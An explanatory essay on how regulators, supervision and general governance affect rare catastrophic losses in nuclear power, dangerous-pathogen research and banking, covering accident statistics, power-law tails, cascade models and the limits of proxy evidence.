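# Institutional quality and the governance of catastrophic technology risks

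## What counts as a good institution and what counts as tail risk

Nuclear reactors, laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, and banks have a similar pattern of losses. Most are minor, but a rare event does, or could do, more harm than all the others combined. Governments have responded with licences, inspectors, insurance schemes and treaties. Researchers in economics, law and safety engineering have tried to work out which features of these institutions lower the risk, and people who design oversight for advanced AI now use their findings. The main difficulty is that most of the evidence concerns minor losses.

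### Tail risk

Tail risk is the risk of events that are rare but so severe that they make up much of the total expected harm. (The "tail" is the thin far end of a graph that plots how often losses of each size occur.)

Suppose an industry has ten ordinary accidents a year, each costing $1 million, and on average one disaster a century, costing $50 billion. The ordinary accidents cost $10 million a year. The disaster has a 1 per cent chance of happening in any year, so its expected cost is $500 million a year. About 98 per cent of the expected harm therefore comes from an event that most people in the industry will never see.

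Now suppose a reform halves the number of ordinary accidents but distracts engineers from the larger hazard, so that the yearly chance of disaster rises from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The reform saves $5 million a year but adds $50 million a year in expected losses. Nobody would notice the added risk for a long time, because the accident statistics would improve and the chance of thirty years without a disaster would fall only from 74 to 72 per cent.

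Tail risk in this sense is relative to an activity and need not threaten humanity. Writers on global catastrophic risk use a much higher threshold. *The Cartography of Global Catastrophic Governance* (Rhodes and Kemp, 2024) reserves that term for risks that could plausibly kill at least a tenth of the world's population, or about 800 million people today. No reactor accident or banking crisis has come close to that toll, but a pandemic conceivably could.

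### Rules, regulators, supervision and safety practice

The word "regulation" covers four things, and each can be good while the others are bad.

Rules are general requirements that apply to every firm of a given kind, such as a minimum amount of capital for a bank. A regulator is the public body that sets and enforces rules for a dangerous or fragile activity. Supervision is the continuing examination of individual firms or sites by officials who use judgement. Safety practice is what the firm does itself. The Federal Reserve's *About Bank Supervision* gives the example of a bank that limits its lending to any one industry so that a slump there does not cause the bank to fail. An examiner checks whether the bank has such a limit, whether it keeps to it, and whether the limit makes sense. Examiners can require the bank to correct problems they find, but they do not run it.

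The Federal Reserve justifies supervision on the grounds that no set of rules can anticipate every risk. *Bank Supervision*, a research review by Hirtle and Kovner, gives two reasons for it from economic theory. Someone has to check that firms comply, and because a bank's failure hurts people outside the bank, someone also has to act on "soft information", meaning knowledge that can't be reduced to a reported figure, such as an examiner's impression that managers do not understand their own positions. Eisenbach, Haughwout and colleagues, describing the work at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, also distinguish supervision from rule-writing. Supervisors look for unsafe or unsound practices and make sure that firms correct them. The Congressional Research Service's *Financial Reform* also separates supervision from enforcement, the action an agency takes against a firm that has broken the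 rules.

A study that finds fewer failures after inspectors became stricter is evidence about the effect of supervision and doesn't support adding more rules.

### The features of an effective institution

Institutional quality is the extent to which an institution has the features thought to make it do its job well. The usual list is roughly as follows:

- Independence from industry and from politicians lets officials refuse or halt a project that is profitable or popular.
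- Competent staff can recognise a hazard that the operator has missed or played down.
- Legal powers, and the willingness to use them, turn an inspector's finding into a repair or a shutdown before anyone comes to harm.
- Honesty, among officials and operators alike, keeps the records in line with the true state of the plant.
- Approval in advance puts the burden of proof on the applicant at a time when stopping is still cheap.
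- Exposure to losses, through liability or insurance, gives owners a financial reason to prevent accidents.
- Learning from near misses (events that could have become serious accidents and did not) provides warnings without the disaster.
- International inspection gives other countries a check on a government that hides or neglects a danger to its neighbours.

These are hypotheses, and testing them requires defining quality by the features rather than by the outcome. If an institution counts as good because nothing has gone wrong, then "good institutions prevent disasters" is true by definition. In the example above, even the industry with the worse institution had a 72 per cent chance of a clean record over thirty years.

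The list also leaves out much. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, group the influences on governance as individual, institutional or societal. Institutional quality belongs to the second group, but a regulator relies on the surrounding society for its recruits, courts and budget, so a good regulator may be hard to find in a badly run state and even harder to maintain.

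### Reactors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses commercial reactors, writes the safety rules and inspects the plants. Other countries with reactors have their own regulators, and the International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety standards and sends review teams to governments that invite them. The worst outcome is a core meltdown with a large release of radioactive material, as at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011.

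Approval in advance is central to the system. Even a rule meant to speed up licensing keeps this requirement. According to the NRC's announcement, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing Using DOE and DOW Reactor Test* (2026), companies may now support an application with data from demonstration reactors of the Departments of Energy and War, but they must still prove compliance and identify any difference in design, site or hazards that could affect safety.

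That rule is part of a much larger revision under Executive Order 14300, which directs the NRC to license reactors faster. In September 2026 the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter to the NRC's chairman. Its signatories counted 47 regulations, 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents in the revision, and also listed a reorganisation and changes to the inspection programme. Older American evidence may therefore apply less well to the present NRC.

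### Dangerous pathogens

This field has no single equivalent of the NRC. The US government oversees the riskiest experiments mainly by attaching conditions to the research grants it awards. A separate federal programme registers and inspects laboratories that hold any agent on a list of dangerous agents, whoever funds the work. The worst outcome is a pandemic that begins with an escape from a laboratory.

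The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, starts from the premise that the potential benefits of some research do not outweigh its potential risks, and that nobody should do it. The policy ends federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly work that gives a pathogen new and more harmful properties. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu), lists some of the seven kinds of experiment under the ban, including making a pathogen spread more easily or evade the immune system, and reviving an extinct one such as the 1918 influenza virus.

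To determine whether a project falls under the ban, researchers must keep assessing their own work, and the funding agencies are to set up a government board that reviews proposals and makes a recommendation to the funder, according to the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease news service (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). Huxiu's article calls this board independent. It is more independent than a funder reviewing its own grants, but less independent than a separate regulator would be, because the funders establish it and it only makes recommendations. Reason (2025) pointed out the year before that creating a regulator outside the department that pays for the research would take an act of Congress. The policy does not yet cover privately funded work, but an interagency group is to explore extending it.

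Strong institutions are even rarer at the international level. Rhodes and Kemp report that the Chemical Weapons Convention has an organisation of around 500 staff, a budget of about €70 million a year and a system of inspections. The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, by contrast, had a support unit of three people and no means of verification at the time of their survey.

### Banks

Three federal agencies supervise American banks: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which also insures deposits. State agencies supervise some banks too.

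A single bank's failure is routine. The FDIC's annual counts, in FRED's *Failures of all Institutions for the United States and Other Areas*, total nearly 3,500 failures between 1934 and 2025. Failures come in waves, and almost two-thirds of these occurred from 1982 to 1992, including 530 in 1989, whereas 2005 and 2006 had none. United Fidelity Bank, which regulators closed in November 2026, was the seventh to fail that year (Duster, 2026, *Federal regulators close United Fidelity in biggest U.S. bank closure since 2024*).

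The worst outcome is a systemic crisis, in which much of the banking system fails or needs rescue at once. Laeven and Valencia (2026), in *Systemic Banking Crises Database*, count 164 worldwide between 1970 and 2025, including borderline cases. They require both significant distress in the banking system and significant government intervention, such as nationalisations, guarantees or large asset purchases. Very heavy losses qualify even without significant intervention, for instance if banks holding a fifth of the system's assets close. In high-income countries the median crisis cost the government 6.7 per cent of a year's GDP. Output over the first four years fell short of its earlier trend by a total of about 32 per cent of one year's GDP, though Laeven and Valencia warn that other shocks account for part of that shortfall.

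The definition is awkward for studying prevention because it does not distinguish a narrowly averted disaster from a quiet year. Credit Suisse held 14.2 per cent of Swiss banking assets when it failed in March 2023. The Swiss National Bank's emergency lending came to 4.5 per cent of the banking system's liabilities, just under the database's 5 per cent threshold, and a rival bank took Credit Suisse over. The episode therefore, reasonably, does not count as a systemic crisis.

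### How the three fields differ

Researchers can compare thousands of bank failures and well over a hundred systemic banking crises, although the crises are not fully independent, since a common shock often strikes several countries together. There have been only a handful of severe reactor accidents. Officially, no pandemic has begun in research, but that is disputable. The influenza that returned in 1977 may have come from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. Huxiu's article describes a continuing split over COVID-19 between people who think the virus may have been engineered and people who think the evidence points to wild or farmed animals.

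The losses also differ in kind. Governments can compensate depositors after a bank fails. A reactor contains a fixed amount of radioactive material, which limits the damage somewhat, while a virus that spreads well between people multiplies after it escapes. Researchers have the best data on bank failures, which are the most reparable of these disasters, and hardly any on pandemics caused by escaped viruses, which could be the worst.

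### Capture and moral hazard

Two ideas explain most of what people fear will go wrong with the institutions described above.

Capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it regulates, and it need not involve bribes. Livermore (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, an essay on how American agencies choose their priorities, mentions two ordinary pressures. Agencies have small enforcement budgets and depend on firms to comply voluntarily, so they value good relations with those firms. Officials may also want to keep a good reputation with companies that could later employ them. But supervision depends on the same closeness, because an examiner who never talks to bankers will collect very little soft information.

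Capture is also hard to diagnose from a decision alone. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing the requirement that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable" with defined thresholds. A captured regulator might do that, but so might one under pressure from the White House, or one that had correctly concluded that the old requirement's costs exceeded its benefits. Acharya (2026) reports in *‘Independence does not mean isolation’* that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, defends the agency's autonomy while arguing that rising demand for electricity obliges regulators to move faster. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how the agency reached its decision, and the Senate letter requests that information.

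For tail risks, capture is more likely to show up as an agency's failure to act. Livermore argues that catastrophic risks grow mostly through inaction, and that the White House office that reviews American regulations is badly placed to help because it examines the rules agencies propose and has little say over the ones they leave unwritten. He thinks agencies are sometimes too strict and sometimes too lax, depending on the circumstances, and rejects as a caricature the common view that they are naturally overzealous. The sixteen officials and experts whom Nathan and Hyams interviewed in 2019 and 2020 were gloomier, and several thought that governance improves only after a disaster. The sample was small and recruited largely through personal contacts, so the interviews cannot settle whether these insiders were right.

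Moral hazard means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. For example, suppose a bank has $10 from its owners and $90 borrowed from depositors. It can make a bet that is equally likely to gain $20 or lose $40. The bet loses $10 on average, but the owners make an average profit of $5, because they gain $20 if it succeeds and lose only their own $10 if it fails. The depositors or their insurer bear the other $30 of the loss.

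Wary depositors would see this and take their money elsewhere. Insurance and the expectation of a rescue both remove their reason to be wary. About 90 per cent of the deposits at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank were uninsured when depositors ran on both in March 2023, but the authorities protected all the deposits. Laeven and Valencia credit the early intervention with stopping the runs from spreading. The intervention also gave large depositors elsewhere some reason to expect the same treatment next time.

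The gap between those who take a risk and those who bear it can be wider in research. Nathan and Hyams note that some scholars treat the danger from new technology as an externality, a cost of research that no party in the market pays. A laboratory that started a pandemic could not come close to compensating the victims, and its budget leaves out the harm it could not compensate unless a law or an insurer makes it pay something in advance.

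## What the accident record can show about rare catastrophes

### Why a clean record proves little

Suppose a country has 100 reactors. Each reactor's chance of core damage (melting of its fuel) in any year is 1 in 100,000 under a good regulator and 1 in 10,000 under a mediocre one. Over thirty years, the reactors accumulate 3,000 reactor-years of operation, so the expected number of accidents is 0.03 under the good regulator and 0.3 under the mediocre one. The chance of no accident is 97 per cent (e^−0.03) under the good regulator and 74 per cent (e^−0.3) under the mediocre one.

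Thirty years without an accident therefore favour the good regulator by odds of only 1.3 to 1. Someone who started out thinking the two equally likely should end up 57 per cent confident that the regulator is good. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 33,000 reactor-years without an accident, or more than three centuries in this country.

An accident is more informative, because exactly one accident in thirty years is 7.6 times as likely with the mediocre regulator as with the good one. It still doesn't prove that the regulator is mediocre. If 33 countries of this size all had good regulators, at least one of them would more likely than not have an accident in thirty years.

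Statisticians have a shortcut for records with no events, the "rule of three". After n trials without an event, the highest rate that remains plausible at the usual 95 per cent level is about 3/n. The reason is that a rate r gives a chance of e^(−rn) of seeing nothing, and this falls to 5 per cent when rn is about 3. For 3,000 clean reactor-years the limit is 1 in 1,000, which is ten times worse than the mediocre regulator. Showing in this way that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean reactor-years. The whole world had accumulated about 19,000 by the end of 2021, according to Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?*

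Comparing institutions is even harder. If a reform halved the accident rate, a study that followed equal numbers of reformed and unreformed reactors would need about 70 core-damage accidents to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

### Safety assessments and the record

Engineers can't wait that long, so they calculate the rate instead, using a method called probabilistic safety assessment (PSA). They list the events that could begin an accident, such as a burst pipe or a loss of outside power. For each one, they draw a tree of what could happen next, depending on whether each safety system works, and give every branch a probability. If a certain pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that sequence damages the core once in 100,000 years. They add up the rates of all such sequences to get the plant's core-damage rate. *Analysis of precursor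 accidents in nuclear power* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) reports that the assessment for the Leibstadt plant in Switzerland covers 21,730 individual failures and errors and has more than 10,000 pages of documentation.

Typical results for existing reactors lie between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and those for the newest designs are lower. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (Sornette, Maillart and Kröger, 2013) lists what such figures tend to leave out. Analysts usually model one reactor at a time, consider only unintentional failures, and treat the plant as nearly closed off from its surroundings. They allow only crudely for common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards counted as independent. No one can prove that the list of accident sequences is complete. According to Wheatley and colleagues,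 the NRC's models missed 30 per cent of the significant warning events at American plants between 2000 and 2010.

At the calculated rate of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, the industry's first 15,000 reactor-years should have produced 0.15 core-damage accidents, with an 86 per cent chance of none. But five commercial reactors melted down: one at Three Mile Island in 1979, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima Daiichi. That is an average of 1 in 3,000 reactor-years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

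The three Fukushima reactors failed together, so it is fairer to count them as one accident. The chance of three or more accidents would then have been about 0.05 per cent if the true rate were 1 in 100,000, and 19 per cent if it were 1 in 10,000. The record rules out the optimistic end of the range as a historical world average and is compatible with the pessimistic end. Visualizing Energy gets a higher rate, one per 1,900 reactor-years, by counting ten core melts, but many of these involved early experimental reactors.

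PSA specialists think this comparison is unfair. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) reports their reply that critics ignore the limits of many assessments, which cover only normal operation or only accidents that begin inside the plant. A rate calculated for one modern Swiss plant also does not apply to a Soviet reactor of another design. Both points are correct, but the first is a strange defence of the number, because an assessment that leaves out tsunamis does not give the chance of a meltdown at a plant on the Japanese coast. Specialists mostly value PSA for finding weak points and comparing designs, and the absolute figure matters less for those purposes.

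The best support for the specialists comes from precursors, events that would have damaged the core if something else had also gone wrong. Analysts estimate the probability that each precursor would have led to core damage, add these probabilities, and divide by the reactor-years observed. For example, 100 precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of core damage, imply a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Wheatley and colleagues applied the method to the American fleet and found that the core-damage rate had fallen about a hundredfold since Three Mile Island, to a level close to current PSA figures. Two of the four authors, Kröger and Sornette, had earlier criticised PSA for underestimating the risk, and a third worked at the Leibstadt nuclear plant.

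The check is only partly independent, however, because the precursors' probabilities come from PSA models or rough severity scores. If the models omit a route to disaster, it will be missing from the precursor estimate too. Such omissions can matter a great deal. For Japan, South Korea and India, the estimated rate is 1.4 per 10,000 reactor-years without the events of March 2011 and 13.5 with them. An analyst who did the same calculation in 2010 would have had little reason to report anything near the higher figure.

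### From small accidents to large ones

Core melts are too few to show how often accidents of each size occur, so Sornette and colleagues added smaller ones. They used a database compiled by the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool, with 99 events at nuclear facilities that killed someone or did more than $50,000 of damage. The losses followed a power law:

P(loss ≥ S) = C / S^μ

Here C is a constant and μ is the tail exponent, which measures how fast the frequency of losses falls as their size grows. They estimated μ at about 0.7, which makes losses ten times as large only about five times as rare. If an accident costing at least $10 million happens once a year on average, one costing at least $100 million happens about every five years and one costing at least $1 billion about every 25 years. Each tenfold range of losses therefore adds about twice as much to the expected yearly loss as the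 range below it. Losses above $1 billion occurred about a hundred times as often as a standard PSA curve from the 1970s predicted.

When the exponent is below 1, the average loss is infinite unless there is a largest possible accident, in which case the average depends on the size of that accident. Wheatley and colleagues calculated the average for accidents costing more than $20 million, using an exponent of 0.55. They expected about one such accident a year. If nothing can be worse than Fukushima, the average loss is $1.5 billion. It rises to $5.4 billion if the worst possible accident is ten times as costly as Fukushima, and to $20 billion if it is a hundred times as costly. The frequency of ordinary accidents is the same in all three cases.

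Sornette and colleagues split the record at Three Mile Island and at Chernobyl to see whether the tail had changed as the industry became safer. They say the rate of incidents fell by roughly 70 per cent after Chernobyl, but the yearly rates they give, 3.6 before and slightly above 2 after, amount to a fall of a little over 40 per cent. They could detect no change in the proportion of accidents that became very large. They concluded that the industry had become better at preventing accidents but not noticeably better at limiting their size.

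Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette enlarged the data to 174 events and compared those costing more than $20 million before and after 1980. The median loss fell from $283 million to $77 million, and the number of accidents per reactor also fell, especially after Chernobyl. But the tail of the loss distribution grew heavier. Before 1980, the frequency of very large losses dropped quickly as size increased. Afterwards, losses fitted a power law with an exponent of about 0.55.

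The two studies agree that accidents became less frequent and that the distribution of their sizes did not change after Chernobyl. They disagree about the change around 1980. Disasters became rarer by the same proportion as accidents generally if Sornette and colleagues are right, but by a smaller proportion, or not at all, if the later study is right.

Neither result is secure. Sornette and colleagues give a rate of 0.55 events a year for the years before Three Mile Island, which implies only about a dozen events in their earliest period. A test on so few events would detect only a huge change in the tail. The later result depends on a few extreme cases. Billion-dollar accidents became less common after 1980, and only four of the fifteen costliest events in the 2015 data date from then. But three of those four (Fukushima, Chernobyl and a 1995 accident at Tsuruga in Japan) each cost more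 than $10 billion, and none of the eleven earlier events did.

Wheatley and colleagues also suspected that the worst accidents are "dragon kings", events even larger than the power law predicts. On a scale of radiation released, four accidents cluster far above the rest, which may mean that accidents escalate uncontrollably past a certain point. The fit used fifteen accidents. The cluster may be real, but radiation released is a poor measure of harm. Three Mile Island, one of the four, scores almost as high as Chernobyl, although people living nearby received, on average, about a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, according to Visualizing Energy.

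### How failures escalate

Sornette and colleagues explain the heavy tail with a model of cascading failures. In a simplified version, an initial failure causes a loss S₀. The failure has probability β of getting past each safeguard it reaches, and each time it does, the loss grows by a factor of Λ.

The chance that a failure escalates at least n times is β^n, and by then the loss is S₀ × Λ^n. To find the chance of a loss of at least S, set S = S₀ × Λ^n, which gives n = ln(S/S₀) / ln Λ. Putting this into β^n gives

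P(loss ≥ S) = (S/S₀)^(ln β / ln Λ)

This is a power law with tail exponent μ = −ln β / ln Λ. If each escalation multiplies the loss by Λ = 10 and happens with probability β = 1/5, then μ = 1.61 / 2.30 = 0.7, which matches the exponent in the 99-event data.

Such an industry can become safer either by preventing initial failures or by reducing β by stopping escalation. The table compares halving the number of initial failures with halving β, starting from 1,000 initial failures, Λ = 10 and β = 0.2.

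| Size of loss | No change | Half as many initial failures | Half the chance of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any loss | 1,000 | 500 | 1,000 |
| At least 10 times the initial loss | 200 | 100 | 100 |
| At least 100 times | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| At least 1,000 times | 8 | 4 | 1 |

Halving the initial failures halves the number of losses of every size. Halving β makes thousandfold losses an eighth as common, because such a loss has to escalate three times. If the initial loss is $1 million and no accident can grow more than a thousandfold, total losses fall from $13.6 billion to $6.8 billion with half as many initial failures, and to $3.7 billion with half the β. But halving β doesn't change the number of accidents, so an official who tracked only that number would conclude that prevention had worked and that the effort against escalation had not.

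Initial failures, which are visible, can also become less frequent while β, which is hidden, gets worse. If initial failures halve but β rises from 20 per cent to just over 25 per cent, thousandfold losses are as frequent as before, and any further rise in β makes them more frequent. Wheatley and colleagues mention this pattern as a possible reason for the heavier tail after 1980, since tighter control of complex systems often suppresses small failures but leads to occasional extreme ones. Their data cannot establish that this happened at nuclear plants.

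At a reactor, careful maintenance helps prevent accidents, while backup power, emergency cooling, a strong containment building and an evacuation plan limit escalation. The tsunami of March 2011 also flooded Fukushima Daini, about 10 kilometres south of Daiichi, but one outside power line survived there and the crew saved all the reactors. At a bank, sound lending prevents losses, and capital keeps a loss from turning into a failure. Guarantees like those of March 2023 can stop one failure from causing others. In a laboratory, safe handling of samples helps prevent infections, and rapid detection and isolation help keep an infection from spreading. Escalation matters most in laboratories, because an escaped virus can multiply.

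The model shouldn't be taken literally. When Sornette and colleagues fitted their fuller version to the record, they got many small steps, with β at about 0.95 and Λ at 1.10, rather than β = 0.2 and Λ = 10. The PSA curve corresponded to 0.90 and 1.05. These small differences change the exponent from about 2.2 for the PSA curve to about 0.54 for the record. Far out in the tail, a loss a thousand times larger is about 3 million times rarer with the PSA values but only about 40 times rarer with the values from the record. A small error in estimating how often safeguards fail can therefore cause an enormous error in the estimated frequency of disasters.

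The assumption of a constant β is probably the weakest part. Some safeguards are far stronger than others, and a single flood or negligent owner can weaken several at once. An accident that has already got past two safeguards may therefore be more likely than other accidents to get past the next. Independent teams and separate power supplies are worth paying for partly because they help keep a single cause from weakening several safeguards.

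### Problems with the data

Sornette and colleagues caution that their database "cannot be considered as sufficiently reliable to draw policy recommendations". For the enlarged version, Wheatley and colleagues searched newspapers, press releases, company filings and academic papers in English. They found 7.4 costly events per 1,000 reactor-years in North America and 2.5 in Western Europe. American reactors may have been worse, but this kind of search would find more accidents in the United States even if plants there were equally safe, because American authorities publish a great deal and English-language newspapers cover American plants closely. Comparisons of regulators based on these data would therefore partly measure openness.

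Reporting also changed over time. In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power*, a summary based on 216 events, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) accept that the shift after Three Mile Island reflects fuller reporting as well as better safety. More reports of small accidents would lower the median loss even if no plant became safer, but they could not produce the few enormous losses after 1980.

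The cost of a nuclear event is an imperfect measure of its danger, as several cases in *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) show. A 2007 earthquake shut the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in Japan and cost at least $12.6 billion, mostly in lost electricity, but the event rates 0 on the international severity scale, which runs from 0 to 7. A 1999 criticality accident at a fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers but cost far less, at $200–300 million.

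The estimates are also unstable. The 2015 paper put the cost of Chernobyl at $32 billion. A University of Sussex article on the same project, *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016), put it at $259 billion and raised the cost of Three Mile Island from $2.8 billion to $11 billion.

This hardly affects the tail exponent. The standard estimate uses the logarithms of all the losses, so multiplying one loss out of 59 by eight moves the exponent only from 0.55 to about 0.54. The published version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), therefore still gives 0.5–0.6. But its forecast is different. The 2015 version gave a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, while the published version gives the same chance within 60 to 150 years.

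A more serious problem is deciding what counts as a cost of an accident. In the 2018 database, Wheatley and colleagues included the cost of safety improvements that an accident forced on other plants. On that basis, Three Mile Island cost $110–225 billion, and a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, which damaged no reactor core, cost $32–54 billion. Both happened before 1980. At those values, the later period is no longer the only one with losses above $10 billion, which greatly weakens the claim that the tail grew heavier after 1980. Whether to count the improvements as accident costs is debatable, since they made the other plants safer.

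The 2018 database is the better source. It has about 900 events, more than 90 per cent of them backed by official documents, and its compilers describe it as of much higher quality than Sovacool's. Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima account for about 80 per cent of its total cost, which confirms that a few accidents dominate. Ayoub and Sornette (2022), in *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power risks*, again found a power law, this time in the severity of precursors, with a separate runaway regime for the largest events. The heavy tail therefore also appears in better data, but the evidence that it grew heavier after 1980 still comes from the older collection.

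Estimates of how much the industry learns from its accidents also depend partly on which list of accidents researchers use. Rose and Sweeting (2016) used Sovacool's data and a list from the *Guardian* newspaper, and found little learning with one and none with the other. The American precursors, by contrast, show a great deal of learning. Core melts worldwide are so few that learning would be hard to see in them even if it were large, so the precursors are more informative for this question.

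### Proxy outcomes

Because disasters are so rare, most research on institutions uses frequent, measurable events as proxy outcomes, such as unplanned reactor shutdowns, laboratory spills or bad loans. In the cascade model, these are mostly initial failures. A study that finds fewer shutdowns under a stricter regulator therefore provides evidence about how often initial failures occur, but usually not about β.

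The implication for disasters depends on why the shutdowns fell. If the regulator made plants more careful about everything, including their backup generators, then β fell too, and the study understates the benefit. If the regulator affected only routine maintenance, disasters fell in the same proportion as shutdowns. But managers who know that officials count shutdowns may take staff away from emergency equipment, or keep a reactor running when they should stop it. In that case, shutdowns fall while disasters become more likely. A researcher who has only the number of shutdowns can't tell which of these happened.

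Proxies are better when they more directly measure how problems escalate. For a reactor, these include how often emergency generators fail when tested and what fraction of faults get past the next safeguard. For banks, the loss as a share of a failed bank's assets shows how long supervisors let the trouble grow, which a count of failures does not.

The proxy and the disaster may also have different causes. Ayoub and Sornette attribute 95 per cent of nuclear risk to factors outside the plant's own systems. Of the 1,250 events in *The ETH Zurich Curated Nuclear Events Database*, which experts classified individually, only 52 per cent began outside the nuclear island, the part of a plant that contains the reactor and its main safety systems. If most of the danger comes from floods, earthquakes and failures of the electricity grid, reducing ordinary pump faults will do little to lower it.

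Any proxy based on operators' reports has a further defect, because honest operators report more events and so can look less safe. French operators report about 12,000 events a year, of which they class 600–800 as significant for safety, according to Wheatley and colleagues. The French regulator, ASN, cautions in its annual report for 2024 that such counts are not in themselves a measure of safety, and it encourages operators to report. A regulator that wins operators' trust may therefore see its figures get worse. Real improvement also makes the data less useful. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has pointed out that as incidents become rarer, the data support fewer statistical conclusions.

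### Ranking the evidence

For deciding whether a feature of an institution causes fewer accidents, the main kinds of evidence rank roughly as follows.

1. Natural experiments on proxy outcomes come highest. In a natural experiment, an accident of history changes an institution for some firms or places and not for others, for reasons unrelated to their risk. If a redrawn boundary gives some banks a stricter supervisor, later differences between them and their neighbours are probably due to the supervisor. The weakness is the step from the proxy to the catastrophe.

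2. Cross-country regressions look for a statistical link between institutions and outcomes across many countries. They can sometimes use disasters themselves, as with the systemic banking crises in Laeven and Valencia's database. But countries with strong regulators also tend to be richer, more open and better at building things, and no list of control variables removes all such differences. A disaster can also prompt a country to improve its regulator, which confuses cause and effect.

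3. Case studies follow one disaster, or one narrow escape, in detail. They can show how a weakness in an institution allowed a failure to escalate. They say little about how often that happens, because researchers choose cases in which something went wrong and seldom look at the plants that had the same weakness and no accident. Comparing two similar plants struck by the same event is much better.

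4. Official inquiries have powers that researchers lack, including access to documents and sworn witnesses, so they are often the best source on what happened. Their conclusions about causes deserve less weight. The investigators know how the story ended, and a government may have set the terms of the inquiry to protect itself or to blame somebody.

Inquiries are usually better evidence than natural experiments about how failures escalate. Natural experiments on bad loans or reactor shutdowns seldom include a safeguard under extreme stress, whereas an inquiry may establish to the minute when the last safeguard failed and who could have prevented it. A claim that some feature of an institution reduces tail risk therefore needs a credible comparison showing that the feature changes behaviour, and evidence from real disasters or near-disasters that this behaviour stops a failure from growing.

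## Whether generally well-governed countries suffer fewer and smaller disasters

The broadest claim about institutions is that good government in general protects people from catastrophe. If so, a country that wanted safe reactors and laboratories could concentrate on honest officials, fair courts and a capable civil service, and the design of its nuclear or biosafety regulator would matter less. Almost all the evidence comes from comparisons between countries, and most of it concerns floods, storms, earthquakes and COVID-19.

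### How researchers score a whole government

The World Bank scores more than 200 economies each year on six aspects of governance. Two are political: whether citizens can choose their government and hold it to account, and how safe that government is from violent overthrow. Two concern what the state can do: government effectiveness and regulatory quality. The last two are respect for the law and freedom from corruption. The scores combine 35 existing sources, including surveys of households and firms and assessments by outside experts (Jiang, Jain and colleagues, 2025, *The Worldwide Governance Indicators*). All of these sources measure perceptions. The Corruption Perceptions Index, which covers only corruption, combines 13 sources (Transparency International, *Short Methodology Note*).

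Perceptions are sometimes the only usable data, because bribery leaves few records and courts may not apply laws as written. But Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that ideology, expectations and recent events can influence perceptions. A badly handled disaster could therefore lower a country's score. A researcher who then compared scores with deaths would find a link even if the government had been no worse than others before the disaster.

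"Regulatory quality" in these indicators means the government's ability to make policies and regulations that promote private sector development. It does not measure safety regulation, and a government that licensed dangerous plants quickly and with little scrutiny could in principle score well on it. The six scores also tend to rise and fall together, partly because many sources are used for more than one score, so a study that finds an effect of the rule of law but none of corruption has probably not separated the two.

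The most important omission from general governance scores, for technology risks, is the quality of individual regulators. The United States has one score for government effectiveness, although it has a separate agency that licenses reactors and no equivalent for dangerous pathogens. According to the World Bank's *Worldwide Governance Indicators* (2025), the general scores are often too coarse to guide the design of specific reforms. Researchers have built narrower measures for some fields, such as an index of bank supervisors' independence.

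### Deaths from floods, storms and earthquakes

In the best-known test, *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters* (2005), the economist Matthew Kahn compared annual deaths from natural disasters in 73 countries between 1980 and 2002 to examine how much income, geography and institutions accounted for the differences. Richer countries had about as many disasters as poorer ones but fewer deaths. Kahn describes economic development as implicit insurance against natural shocks.

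Democracies and countries with better institutions also had fewer deaths, though the result for democracy is weaker. Díaz and Larroulet (2021), in *Impact of Institutions in the Aftermath of Natural Disasters*, report that the effect of democracy was only of borderline statistical significance, while higher scores on the World Bank's governance indicators were associated with fewer deaths overall. But those indicators begin in 1996, so for most of the period Kahn studied, the scores were measured after the deaths they are supposed to explain.

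The disaster records are also incomplete. Kahn, like many later researchers, used EM-DAT, an international database that includes only events that did substantial harm to people. Tol (2021), in *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters*, points out that a country able to protect itself from a storm is less likely to have that storm recorded as a disaster. The finding that rich countries have as many disasters as poor ones is therefore uncertain. The finding about deaths is more reliable, because the missing events killed few people and would add little to a country's yearly total.

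Tol also reviewed later studies. Most of those that measured institutions found less harm where institutions were better, though a few found no clear effect or the opposite. The direction of causation is also uncertain, because disasters slow economic growth and can change how much governments spend. In his own analysis, countries with larger public sectors were better at preventing extreme events from doing any harm, which mattered more than limiting harm once it occurred.

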